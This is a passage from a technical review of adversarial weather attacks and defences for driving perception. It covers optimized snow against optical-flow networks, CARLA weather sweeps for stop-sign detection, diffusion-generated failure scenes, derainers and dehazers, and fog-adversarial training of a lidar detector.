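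The attack ran on the training frames of Sintel, an optical-flow dataset based on an animated film. These frames come with depth and camera data. The scores below are the average change in predicted motion, in pixels, between the clear and altered frames. The noise comes from PCFA, a norm-bounded attack on optical flow.

| Network | Random snow | Optimized snow | Optimized noise |
|---|---|---|---|
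| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 11.77 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 10.29 | 16.28 | 13.82 |
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 9.94 | 7.83 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 12.96 |
| GMA | 4.14 | 9.85 | 12.83 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 14.68 |

The random-snow column is the control that the KITTI rain experiment lacked. Optimized snow produced 1.4 to 2.4 times as much change as random snow, so random snow alone produced 42–71% of the effect. A second control, with plain grey particles on 115 pairs of frames, gave similar ratios.

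The networks rank quite differently in the last two columns. FlowFormer was the most vulnerable to noise and the least vulnerable to snow. The researchers suggest that the more accurate networks recognize single flakes as small moving objects, while the less accurate ones spread a flake's motion over its surroundings.

Even these searches did not find the worst snow. In the grey-particle test, optimizing only colour and transparency changed SpyNet's output by 8.94 pixels, but optimizing positions as well changed it by 7.78. A perfect search would have reached at least 8.94 in the second case, since it could have left the positions unchanged. The optimizer took much smaller steps in that case, which may be why it fell short.

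Optimized fog changed the six networks' predictions by 0.73 to 3.37 pixels, while random fog had changed them by 3.24 to 5.87. These results suggest the opposite of the researchers' conclusion that optimization amplifies the effect of weather. The two fog tests used different sets of frames, which could explain part of the gap. The attack's target may also explain some of it, because the optimization pulled predictions toward zero motion rather than pushing them as far as possible from the clear-weather result.

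Snow optimized to attack one network had little effect on others. Schmalfuss and colleagues measured how close the snow brought each network to predicting no motion. Snow optimized on GMA brought GMA 64% closer to that prediction than random snow did, while snow optimized on FlowNet2 or SpyNet brought it 13–16% closer. Against SpyNet, snow optimized on the other two networks was slightly less effective than random snow.

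As a defence, the researchers retrained RAFT with random snow added to half of one set of training frames. The change caused by random snow fell from 4.19 to 0.91 pixels, and the change caused by optimized snow fell from 9.93 to 3.76. The change caused by optimized rain, which was not in the training data, also fell, from 8.02 to 5.96. Accuracy on clear frames improved slightly. Because the added snow was random, this was data augmentation rather than adversarial training. The researchers did not test training on optimized snow, so it is unclear whether the extra computation would have helped.

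### From moving pixels to labelled pixels

The renderer would need few changes for use against a segmenter, because it produces ordinary images and gradients can pass through it back to each flake. A segmentation loss would replace the motion term. Each flake would have five adjustable parameters instead of eight, since the attack would target only one frame. The snow doesn't move any cars or people, so the original pixel labels would still apply, although an opaque flake could completely hide a very small pedestrian.

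The researchers also rendered random weather on KITTI's street scenes by filling in the incomplete depth maps and estimating the camera's movement. Fog did more harm relative to snow on KITTI than on Sintel, which they attribute partly to KITTI's deeper scenes. They did not run the optimized attack on KITTI.

The scores themselves provide little evidence about segmentation, because a flow network matches pixels between two frames and a single-frame segmenter does not. Falling flakes disrupt that matching because they move differently from the objects behind them. The correct output also differs between the two tasks. When a half-transparent flake drifts past a wall, a flow network that outputs the flake's motion is arguably correct, so the researchers measured changes in the output instead of errors. A segmenter has no class for snowflakes, so it should always label the wall.

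As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack that optimizes snow against a detector or segmenter for street scenes. Of the earlier attacks that *Distracting Downpour* lists, only a general pattern generator by Xiangbo Gao and colleagues both covers snow and has attacked object detection and instance segmentation. It ignores scene depth. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) optimizes patches of snow stuck to road signs. It fooled a classifier in all but two cases, but the classifier did not have to locate the signs.

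Li and colleagues come closest on driving data. Their weather on KITTI included snow, but the flakes came from a fixed random pool that an optimizer could not rearrange.

### A simulated drive toward a stop sign

A simulator stores the position of everything in the scene, so it can change the fog, rain and sun without a separate depth map. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used the open driving simulator CARLA to send a car toward a stop sign at 30 miles an hour. They ran five detectors trained on everyday photographs (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR) on images from the car's front camera.

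The first experiment varied five weather settings, with three values each. Cloud, rain and fog were at 0, 33 or 67% of CARLA's scale. The sun was in one of three compass directions, at 10 degrees below the horizon or 23 or 57 degrees above it. The experiment tested each combination with the sign in full view and with each of three objects that obscured or camouflaged it to different degrees, for a total of $3^5 \times 4 = 972$ scenarios. A second experiment of 1,056 scenarios extended the weather to CARLA's full range and added altered signs and more obstacles.

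Vassilev and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five detectors' confidence at each distance from the sign, counting any confidence below 0.2 as zero. They used the standard deviation to measure sensitivity, reasoning that detectors disagree when a scene is difficult. Their safety criterion required the mean to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of 25.55 metres.

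Disagreement between detectors is a risky measure of danger. If two detectors have a confidence of 0.9 and three have 0, the standard deviation is 0.44, but if all five miss the sign, it falls to 0, the same as when all five are certain they see it. Vassilev and colleagues recognize this and treat a low mean with a low spread as a failure of the whole system, so the mean is the better indicator of danger.

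Fog and the height of the sun mattered most. YOLOv8's confidence fell as the fog thickened, whether or not anything obscured the sign, and its results varied most with 67% fog at night. The paper gives separate weather results only for YOLOv8 and describes the other detectors as following similar trends, so it offers no ranking of which weather hurt each one most. The combined results do include some instructive cases:

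| Weather | Obstacle or change | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | Parked ambulance | about 0 | 13.6 m |
| 67% rain, night | Parked ambulance | about 0 | 12.6 m |
| 67% rain, 33% cloud, day | Parked ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| 67% cloud, 33% rain, 33% fog, night | Parked ambulance | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| 100% rain and cloud, 57% fog, low sun | Tree | 0.70 | 8 m |
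| Clear, high sun | Altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| 71% fog, low sun | Altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

Vassilev and colleagues attribute the failures in the rainy cases to rain and occlusion together, but from the table, the ambulance appears to be the main cause. With the ambulance in place, the detectors missed the sign at the stopping distance even on a clear day, and bad weather delayed recognition by only another metre or two.

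Fog and low sun had a clearer effect on the altered sign, lowering confidence at the stopping distance from 0.40 to 0.02. But confidence then settled above the threshold sooner than in clear weather. The published cases are hand-picked, and the paper doesn't report what share of all the scenarios was unsafe.

Rain is probably more dangerous than these results imply. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a car at this speed needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 on wet, but they used the dry-road distance in every simulated scenario. A detector that recognized a sign at 30 metres in heavy rain would have passed the test, although the car could not have stopped in time.

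The study also tests detection only of stop signs, and people appear in some scenes only as obstacles. Two drives with a real car showed similar delays and sudden drops in confidence, but a person standing in front of the sign caused these, so the drives don't confirm the results for fog. CARLA's weather is simplified, its pictures are not photorealistic, and its fog scale has no stated visibility in metres.

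### A grid and a guided search

The CARLA study is a sweep, which tests every setting on a list fixed in advance. An optimized attack uses each result to choose the next setting. If a detector fails only between 45 and 55% fog, a sweep whose nearest settings are 33 and 67% misses the failure.

A finer grid soon becomes impractical. Five settings with three values each make 243 combinations, but with ten values each they make 100,000. Vassilev and colleagues call this a basic limit of their design and propose random sampling or a search guided by the most sensitive scenarios. They had already guided their search to a small extent by using the first experiment to choose the weather for the second.

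Like the blur search in *Poltergeist*, Li and colleagues' program fits a statistical model to the results so far, but it then tests the setting that should most reduce uncertainty about where the detector passes or fails. With three kinds of weather at nine levels each, it stopped after an average of 69 of the 729 possible tests. With fixed limits on the number of tests, it wrongly predicted whether the detector would pass in 23 of 9,120 other weather settings, compared with 87 for a regular grid and 132 for random choices.

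Two of the program's 190 runs with three kinds of weather had still missed too many failures when they stopped. Faster R-CNN failed at only six settings in one run and thirteen in the other, and the program missed one of those settings in each. Small pockets of dangerous weather are therefore hard to find even with a guided search. In CARLA itself, *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) reports that guided search found about four times as many failures in 100 runs as an existing method.

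A sweep needs no gradients, tests every detector on the same scenes, and shows how common failures are across the chosen grid. An optimizer finds a bad case but doesn't show whether nearby cases are bad too. When there are only a few weather settings to vary, a coarse sweep followed by a guided search around the worst results would combine the strengths of both methods.

### Painting a new scene around a car

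Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, placed far fewer limits on an image generator. Their method, AUTHENTICATION, starts with a photograph of a car, a lorry or a drone. One model finds the object's outline, and a diffusion model then repaints everything outside it to match a text prompt, such as one for a photorealistic autumn scene with foggy skies. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps.

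At each step the program also consults an object detector such as Faster R-CNN and changes the noise $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the detector's loss:

$$\epsilon_{\text{optimized}} = \epsilon + \alpha \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} \, \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \epsilon}.$$

$L$ is the detector's loss, covering both class and box errors, $z_t$ is the partly generated image in the generator's compressed representation, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The prompts included fog, rain, snow, night, glare and dust storms.

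The detector failed on 6.58% of the generated images, meaning it missed the object, gave it the wrong class or reported something that wasn't there. It is unclear what total this percentage is based on. It matches 5 out of 76, and one of the paper's tables gives 76 as the number of car images, but a later analysis covers 81 failing car images.

The rate is low for a white-box attack, and it is not compared with the rate for images generated from the same prompts without the detector's guidance. If those images fooled the detector 5% of the time, the guidance would have added almost nothing.

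Zarei and colleagues looked for patterns in the failures and found that the detector tended to miss cars in fog and rain with low contrast. Roadside trees and signs often set off false detections. The detector misclassified cars as trucks when part of the road was visible behind the roof, perhaps because it treated the strip of road as part of the vehicle.

### Was it the weather?

That last failure happened because the generator changed the road, not because of the weather, and it could also happen in sunshine. False detections beside a generated tree or sign are ambiguous, because the object might confuse the detector in any weather. Worse, the generator might add a realistic car in the distance. The detector would be right to report it, but the detection would be counted as an error because the original label covers only the first car.

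The mask stops the generator from changing the car, so a repainted bonnet or wheel can't cause a missed detection. But it also keeps weather from appearing in front of the car. According to the scattering equation, fog with a visibility of 150 metres leaves a car 30 metres away with 55% of its contrast. In these images the car keeps its full contrast, and no snowflakes or rain streaks cross it. A missed detection may therefore mean that the detector relies too much on the background, but it doesn't show how fog in front of a car affects detection.

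Zarei and colleagues edited an image on which the detector had failed, changing the scene from autumn to winter, and the detector still failed. They take this as a sign that the failure is robust. It equally suggests that something common to both versions, rather than the season, caused the failure.

A fair test would keep the generated trees, road and buildings and remove only the weather. If the detector finds the car in the clear version but misses it in fog, the fog caused the failure, whereas a miss in both versions is due to the scenery. Random fog of the same density would again serve as the control for the search. *WeatherProof* (2024) makes a similar clear-versus-bad-weather comparison for segmentation, using pairs of real photographs that share the same labels.

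Newer generators could make the test practical. *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) translates sunny driving videos into bad weather while keeping the vehicles and road layout, and can also translate bad weather into clear. Someone would still have to check the results. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) used a diffusion model to make training images and recommends a filtering step to remove "hallucinated" samples.

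An attack on a different driving task shows that fixing the layout is not enough to identify the cause. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that maps road boundaries from camera images. They forced their generator to follow the true road map because it could otherwise change the number of lanes. They also steered it with text such as "a wet road surface". The attack removed 53.8% of the boundary detections with the wet-road text and 57.7% without such text, so wetness evidently did not cause the boundaries to disappear.

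### Freedom, realism and labels

| | Particle rendering | CARLA sweep | AUTHENTICATION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free settings | About 24,000 for snow, 300 for fog | 5 for weather, plus the obstacle | About 16,000 for a 512 × 512 image |
| Realism | Correct depth and movement, but flakes can be arranged to order | Consistent scene, simplified weather | Photographic look, but no weather in front of the object |
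| Labels | Original labels apply unless flakes hide an object | Exact, even for objects the camera can't see | Reliable only for the object inside the mask |

The count of settings for AUTHENTICATION comes from the generator's starting noise, a grid of 64 × 64 cells with four values each. A higher count does not necessarily mean a stronger attack. Moving one of 3,000 snowflakes changes a few pixels, while changing the generator's noise can replace a hedge with a lorry. The particle attack has more settings but can alter the scene far less, so the failures it causes are easier to trace to weather.

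As with the optimized rain, a realistic look doesn't prove that a scene is possible. Zarei and colleagues found that failing and successful images resembled the original photograph equally, and took this as evidence that the failures weren't unusually unrealistic. But their measures compare a picture with the original, not with real weather. Wang and colleagues had two vision-language models judge realism directly. The models accepted 80–84% of the attacked images and at least 96% of the untouched ones, but they too could judge only appearance, and might well accept the fog behind the bumper.

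The simulator is the best place to begin for a developer who wants to know which weather a pedestrian detector can't handle, because its search gives a fog density and a sun height rather than an arrangement of snowflakes. The particle renderer could then add the same weather to real street images, with the flakes placed at random, to check that the failure isn't an artifact of simulated graphics.

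## Removing rain and haze before perception

A developer whose detector can't handle certain weather can clean the image first instead of changing the detector. A restoration model, or restorer, takes a rainy or foggy image and estimates how the same scene would look in clear air. The unchanged detector or segmenter then runs on that estimate. Researchers call a restorer for rain a derainer and one for fog or haze a dehazer. Most restorers learn from pairs of images, one clear and one with synthetic weather added.

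For fog, the scattering equation gives an idea of what cleaning can achieve. A restorer that knew the atmospheric light $A$ and the transmission $t$ at every pixel could solve for the clear colour:

$$J = A + \frac{I - A}{t}.$$

In the earlier example, a dark coat and the wall behind it differed by only 11 steps at 100 metres, where the transmission $t$ was 0.14. Dividing by $t$ restores the full 80 steps but also multiplies any error in the pixel by about 7, so 2 steps of camera noise become 15. The pedestrian therefore stands out from the noise no better than before. Cleaning helps mainly because the detector was trained on clear pictures, and the cleaned picture is more like them.

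Rain is different because a bright streak can hide what is behind it, so the derainer has to estimate the missing pixels from their neighbours. A wrong estimate matters little on a car but could remove much of a pedestrian 10 pixels wide.

### Training a derainer on optimized rain

Zhai and colleagues, who attacked Faster R-CNN on KITTI, also turned their rain into training material for derainers. They call the defence in *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* "defensive deraining". For each training image, the program generates several layers of optimized rain, each from a new random set of dots. It draws random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, mixes the layers $R_i$ in those proportions, and adds the result to $\hat{X}$, which is either the clear image or a version that already has ordinary synthetic rain:

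$$X^{\text{train}} = \hat{X} + \sum_i w_i R_i.$$

The derainer then learns to recover the clear image from $X^{\text{train}}$. The mixing produces varied rain but weakens the attack. With three equal weights, every streak keeps a third of its brightness, and the blend is no longer the worst rain for any particular model. The layers also come from an attack on perception models rather than on the derainer, so this training is closer to augmentation than to adversarial training.

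Zhai and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 photographs of everyday things, using the ordinary rain that had served as the control for their attack. These are the results for the classifier Inception v3 with a derainer called PReNet:

| Images given to the classifier | Accuracy | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95.9% | |
| Rainy | 54.5% | |
| Rainy, then cleaned by the ordinary derainer | 82.4% | 0.67 |
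| Rainy, then cleaned by the derainer trained with optimized rain | 85.6% | 0.75 |

Ordinary deraining recovered 27.9 of the 41.4 points lost, and using the optimized rain recovered another 3.2. That additional gain ranged from 2.4 to 3.5 points across four classifiers and two derainers.

Some of that gain may come from variety alone. Zhai and colleagues also trained derainers on mixed layers of ordinary rain, but they used this control only to compare the quality of the cleaned images, not in the classification test. They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, which rises as the output gets closer to the clear image. In three of four comparisons, mixing ordinary rain gave 39% to 65% of the improvement that optimized rain gave. In the fourth, it made the images slightly worse.

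More importantly, the test didn't use optimized rain or a detector, so the paper doesn't show how much the new derainer could reduce the damage from the paper's own attack on KITTI.

### Detectors in ordinary weather

Other researchers have put restorers in front of driving detectors, in weather that was not optimized as an attack, and the gains were much smaller than in the classifier test. *Prior-based Domain Adaptive Object Detection for Hazy and Rainy Conditions* (2019) used a Faster R-CNN trained on clear Cityscapes images to detect objects in Foggy Cityscapes. One dehazer improved the score by about 2% and another by about 4%. *Continual All-in-One Adverse Weather Removal with Knowledge Replay on a Unified Network* (2024) reports a gain of 2.94 points of mAP on Foggy Cityscapes from a restorer that handles several kinds of weather, also with an unchanged Faster R-CNN.

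Dehazers can help a detector much more on synthetic haze than on real haze. In *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025), two dehazers raised the mAP of the detector YOLOv10 from 50.5 to 77.9 and 79.9 on photographs with added haze. On RTTS, a collection of real hazy images, the same dehazers raised it from 42.6 to only 45.5 and 46.1. The two sets also contain different photographs, but a gap this large probably means that the dehazers had mainly learned to reverse the formula used to add the haze. In *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), derainers trained on synthetic streaks similarly failed to remove natural drops from pictures taken by moving vehicles, and the paper concluded that deraining alone is not a viable answer.

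Removing rain or haze can also create errors. *TaskGuard* (2026) describes a detector that correctly found a cow in a rainy picture but, after deraining, called it a horse with higher confidence. The paper's method accepts or rejects each restored image by checking whether the restorer's changes fall where the detector is sensitive to them. Small objects, such as distant pedestrians, may be at particular risk. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) suggests that halos and distorted edges left by dehazing alter the few pixels a distant drone occupies.

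### PEARL

*PEARL* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a derainer to remove both rain streaks and norm-bounded noise that an attacker has added to the rainy image. It addresses segmentation on Cityscapes, so both the task and the street scenes are relevant to driving. The rain was synthetic and random, and the attacker optimized only the noise.

Training alternates between an attack and an update. The program takes a rainy image $I$ and searches for the noise $\delta_n$, within the permitted limit, that most raises the loss of a segmenter trained on clear images. The derainer $F$ receives the rainy, noisy image, and the program adjusts it to bring its output closer to the clear image $C$:

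$$\min_F \; \mathcal{L}\bigl(F(I + \delta_n),\, C\bigr).$$

The segmenter's weights stay fixed throughout. It only supplies the gradients that shape the noise, and from that noise the derainer learns which disturbances harm segmentation.

The auxiliary mirror attack changes the derainer's training target from the clear image $C$ to $C + \delta_m$, where $\delta_m$ is a second perturbation computed to lower the segmenter's loss instead of raising it. For example, if darkening a pixel makes the segmenter more confident about a pedestrian, that pixel is slightly darker in the target. The derainer therefore learns to produce images that are a little easier to segment than real clear photographs.

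The table gives the mIoU in per cent for the segmenter PSPNet on rainy Cityscapes images with noise of up to 8 steps out of 255. BIM, PGD and CW are three standard methods for optimizing this noise.

| Defence | Rain + BIM | Rain + PGD | Rain + CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Segmenter trained against noise | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Ordinary derainer | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Derainer and segmenter trained against noise | 31.4 | 31.3 | 34.6 |
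| PEARL | 41.0 | 41.7 | 46.2 |
| PEARL with the mirror attack | 43.8 | 44.6 | 47.7 |

Neither an ordinary derainer nor a segmenter trained against noise but not rain was of any use. PEARL raised the segmentation score from near zero to above 40, and the mirror attack added 1.6 to 2.9 points. The only adversarial noise used to train PEARL's derainer came from BIM. PGD works in nearly the same way as BIM, so the CW results are better evidence that the defence works against other attacks.

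The table has no score for clear, noise-free images, so one can't calculate the recovery fraction. If PSPNet had a plausible mIoU of 75 on those images, the fraction for the PGD column would be 0.58. The table also has no row for the undefended segmenter in rain without noise, so it doesn't separate the rain's damage from the noise's.

Jiao and colleagues report that, with rain but no attacker, segmentation was worse after PEARL than after the ordinary derainer, with an mIoU of 32.0 against 37.5. Yet PEARL's cleaned images were closer to the clear originals, with a PSNR of 33.1 decibels against 31.4. This is a good reason to distrust restorers that researchers have judged on image quality alone.

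The rain-only scores are also puzzling because PEARL's mIoU is lower without attack noise (32.0) than with it (41 to 48), although removing the attack should help. The overall share of correctly labelled pixels does rise, from 84–89% with noise to 96% without, so the researchers may have averaged over classes differently in the two tests. The 5.5-point drop is probably real because it was measured within one test, but scores from the two tests aren't comparable.

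The derainer also worked with a segmenter it had not trained with. When DeepLabv3 replaced PSPNet, PEARL with the mirror attack scored 52.5 under BIM noise, 53.7 under PGD and 41.2 under CW.

### Derainers as targets

Models that remove rain or haze are neural networks, so an attacker can target them directly. In *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues added optimized noise to rainy images and measured how badly six rain-removal models failed. To test the effect on driving perception, they took 100 test images from RainCityscape, a version of Cityscapes with synthetic rain, and ran a segmentation model and a pedestrian detector on the derained images.

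Two attacks use noise to move the derainer's output as far as possible from what it would otherwise have been. The pixel attack measures that distance as squared colour difference. The feature attack uses LPIPS, which compares how a pretrained network represents two images and so reflects their content more than their exact colours. Neither attack uses the segmenter or the detector, so any harm to perception is a side effect of degrading the image.

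Yu and colleagues report a large side effect, with noise of just 2 steps out of 255 enough to ruin the segmentation. Averaged over noise limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, the feature attack reduced mIoU to between 0.10 and 0.25, depending on the derainer. With five of the six derainers, it harmed segmentation more than the pixel attack did, even though its outputs were much closer to the clean images in PSNR.

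Pedestrian detection degraded less, with an average precision of 0.45 to 0.68 under the feature attack. This is only weak evidence that detectors are safe when they run after a derainer, because the noise was not optimized to hide pedestrians.

Yu and colleagues then built a more robust derainer from MPRNet, which had performed best on the driving images. They added attention modules, which let the network strengthen or weaken groups of features, and made several other changes to its structure. They also trained it with an adversarial loss, which penalizes how much the worst permitted noise can change the output. The scores below are averages over the same four noise limits.

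| Derainer | mIoU, pixel attack | mIoU, feature attack | Pedestrian AP, pixel attack | Pedestrian AP, feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPRNet | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Sturdier version | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Same, without the adversarial loss | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Same, without the attention modules | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The paper describes the adversarial loss as the key component. That seems right for image quality on RainCityscape under the pixel attack, but the attention modules mattered more for segmentation. Without them, the adversarially trained derainer did worse than the original MPRNet. The more robust version also cleaned ordinary rainy images slightly less well.

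The object-sensitive attack comes closest to hiding a road user. The attacker picks a patch containing the object and a harmless patch, such as bare road. The attack then adds noise only around the object, chosen so that the derainer's output there resembles, as measured by LPIPS, its normal output for the harmless patch. In the published example, MPRNet's output led the segmenter to label a person on a bicycle as ground, while the sturdier derainer withstood the attack. This is a single example with no success rate, but it shows that an attacker can use a derainer to hide one particular person from the segmenter and leave the rest of the street alone.

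Another variant places the noise only where there is rain, which makes the noise harder to notice. A third keeps the derainer's output almost identical to its input, so the rain stays in the image.

### Noise in foggy city scenes

In *Fooling the Image Dehazing Models by First Order Gradient*, Gui, Cong and colleagues attacked six dehazers in much the same way, using Foggy Cityscapes among other datasets. The dehazers' outputs had a PSNR of 30 to 35 decibels without an attack, 14.8 to 16.0 with optimized noise of up to 2 steps, and 9.7 to 14.0 with noise of up to 8 steps.

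One of the attacks makes a dehazer return its input almost unchanged. The outputs under this attack scored between 14.9 and 15.7, so an uncleaned foggy image appears to score about 15. By this measure, 2 steps of noise were enough to cancel the whole benefit of dehazing, and 8 steps made the result worse than using no dehazer.

Random noise of up to 8 steps left the dehazers with a PSNR of 16.8 to 26.1, so the optimization caused much of the attack's damage. Restricting the attack to the haziest parts of the picture weakened it only slightly. In a street scene those parts are mostly far away, where, according to the scattering equation, a dehazer must amplify the image most.

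Gui and colleagues also passed the dehazed images to SegFormer, a segmenter trained on clear images, and its mIoU fell when they attacked the dehazer. Adversarial training of the dehazer reduced this drop but also lowered mIoU when there was no attack. Image quality showed the same tradeoff. After adversarial training, four dehazers scored 19 to 22.5 decibels under a fresh attack with 8 steps of noise, so they still removed some of the fog. On images without noise, three of them lost 0.5 to 1.5 decibels and the fourth lost 6.9.

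These attacks add faint, optimized noise to the dataset's images and leave the rain or fog in them unchanged, so the results apply to tampering and not to natural weather. A restorer that fails under such noise might still work well on any fog that the scattering equation can produce, because it was trained on that kind of fog.

### Attacking both models at once

The car uses the restorer and the detector as one system, so an attack that fits the system has to pass through both. With $F$ for the restorer, the search for the worst weather becomes

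$$\max_{w \in W} L\bigl(\theta,\, F(g(x, w)),\, y\bigr).$$

An attack on the whole pipeline passes the gradient from the detector's loss back through the restorer to the weather settings. This takes little more work than attacking the detector alone, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published such a test for rain or haze on street scenes. Zhai and colleagues removed ordinary rain. The attacks on derainers and dehazers do not use the perception model's loss, and PEARL's formulas compute the noise on the segmenter without including the derainer in front of it.

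An earlier defence of this design failed against a white-box attack. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, put a denoising network in front of an image classifier and trained it to make the classifier respond to the cleaned image as it would to the original, unattacked one. They reported that this made the classifier more robust even to white-box attacks, and the method won a competition. Jiao and colleagues cite it as one inspiration for PEARL. But in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), Athalye and Carlini ran a standard gradient attack through the denoiser and the classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0%, and they could make the classifier output any wrong label they chose.

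Making the cleaning step non-differentiable doesn't solve the problem. In *Quaternion-Hadamard Network*, Frants and Again (2025) put another network in front of the derainer or dehazer to strip out adversarial noise. They argue that an abrupt threshold in one of its layers blocks gradient attacks. But to train that layer, they replaced the threshold with a smooth approximation, and an attacker could do the same. Athalye and Carlini used this kind of substitution to break a different non-differentiable defence, again reducing accuracy to 0%. Frants and Again also measured only image quality, so the effect on detection is unknown.

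*Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) describes many denoising defences as secure only against "oblivious" attackers, who don't know about the defence. It trains the cleaning network on noise optimized against the whole system, and tests this on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. The same approach would suit PEARL, which could optimize its noise against the derainer and segmenter together.

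No one has yet run a joint attack, so PEARL's scores above 40 are evidence of robustness only against oblivious attackers. The evidence for defensive deraining is more limited, showing only that it helps classifiers in ordinary synthetic rain. Optimized weather may be easier to defend against than noise because it has few settings, which gives an attacker less room to exploit a restorer.

A developer who runs the joint search for dangerous natural weather should repeat it with the restorer switched off, because the detector alone may be able to handle the weather that is worst for the pair.

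## Adversarial training of a lidar detector tested in real fog

A restorer cleans the input and leaves the detector unchanged. The other option is to train the detector on inputs altered to make it fail. *Improving Weather-based OOD Generalisation in Lidar-based Object Detection Models via Adversarial Training* (Batten and Lomuscio, 2025) does this and tests the result in real fog. The detector uses lidar instead of a camera, so its input is a point cloud, a list of the positions where a laser beam hit something, each with the intensity of the reflected light. Its output is a list of three-dimensional boxes.

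### False echoes near the car

A lidar sends out a short laser pulse, times the echo and converts the time into a distance. Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020), in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, give the formula, which in air is

$$R = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}.$$

$R$ is the distance, $c$ is the speed of light and $\Delta t$ is the delay. An echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from an object 30 metres away. A spinning scanner on the roof of a car repeats this measurement about a million times a second, in all directions.

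Fog weakens the echo on the way out and again on the way back. In *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021), the power of an echo from a solid object is

$$P_{\text{fog}} = e^{-2\alpha R}\,P_{\text{clear}}.$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ has the same role as $\beta$ in the camera's fog equation, but the exponent in the lidar equation is twice as large. When both coefficients are 0.02 per metre, a pedestrian 60 metres away keeps 30% of their contrast in a photograph but returns only 9% of the usual laser echo.

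The droplets also reflect light, and their echo is strongest a few metres from the sensor, however far away the solid object is. The receiver sits beside the laser, so it collects little light from the first stretch of the beam, and farther out the echo fades with distance. If the droplets' echo is stronger than the object's, a lidar that reports only the strongest echo records a false point close to the car and loses the real one.

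Because the peak is always at about the same distance, the false points form a ring around the sensor, with gaps where something solid is nearby. In one real scan that Hahner and colleagues show, false points appear on the open side of the road but not on the side with a hill. In *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019) tested four lidars in a fog chamber. When visibility was below 40 metres, the lidars could detect a board with 90% reflectivity only at distances well under 25 metres.

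A distant pedestrian has few lidar points to lose. If the beams are 0.17 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, about 220 hit a person 15 metres away and about 14 hit the same person at 60 metres. About 36 hit a car seen from behind at 60 metres.

### Moving the weakest points, then shifting all of them

Batten and Lomuscio alter each training scan in two steps. The first step imitates the ring without simulating the fog. The program gives every point a score,

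$$S = \frac{I}{e^{r}},$$

where $I$ is the point's intensity and $r$ its distance from the scanner, and selects the points with the lowest scores. With $r$ in metres, distance dominates this score. Moving a point 4.6 metres farther away lowers it as much as cutting the intensity to a hundredth, so the program mostly selects the farthest points in the scan. Real fog is less strict about distance and can spare a bright road sign while hiding a dark coat in front of it.

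The program moves each selected point straight toward the scanner, to the distance where the laser beam first lies entirely within the receiver's view, and adds some random noise to that distance. Hahner and colleagues put this distance at less than two metres. The program then sets the moved point's intensity to the average of the whole scan. This takes much less computation than Hahner and colleagues' simulation, which computes the droplets' echo numerically for every point, in steps of 10 centimetres.

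The second step is a white-box attack that shifts every point in the cloud, including those that the first step left alone. The limit for each coordinate $x$ is

$$|x^* - x| \le 0.001\,|x|.$$

A point 30 metres straight ahead can move 3 centimetres forward or back, and a point in the ring can move about 2 millimetres. The attack doesn't change intensities, because Batten and Lomuscio got their best results that way. They suggest that the detector relies more on position than on intensity, and that attacking both made the task too hard to learn in the time available.

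The optimizer therefore adjusts only the positions of points, not fog density or any other property of the weather. These changes are about as large as the scanner's measurement error of up to 2 centimetres, whereas fog can move a point by tens of metres. They amount to norm-bounded noise applied to points instead of pixels. The method counts as weather-adversarial training only because the ring, which is added without any search, imitates the effect of fog on the sensor.

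The detector is PointRCNN, which Shi, Wang and Li (2018) designed to work directly on point clouds. Its proposal stage sorts the points into foreground and background and proposes a box for each foreground point. Its refinement stage then adjusts the boxes, removes duplicates and classifies each object. The attack targets only the proposal stage, as the optimized rain on KITTI does. Batten and Lomuscio chose this stage because its loss is differentiable. As in ordinary adversarial training, the program repeats the attack as the detector changes, for 50 passes through the data.

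### The Seeing Through Fog data

The scans come from *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019), whose test car drove 10,000 kilometres in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. Annotators marked fog as light when they judged visibility below a kilometre and as dense when they judged it below 100 metres. Batten and Lomuscio trained on 3,469 clear scans and tested on 1,847 other clear scans and 1,732 foggy ones. Hahner and colleagues count 946 of the foggy scans as light fog and 786 as dense fog.

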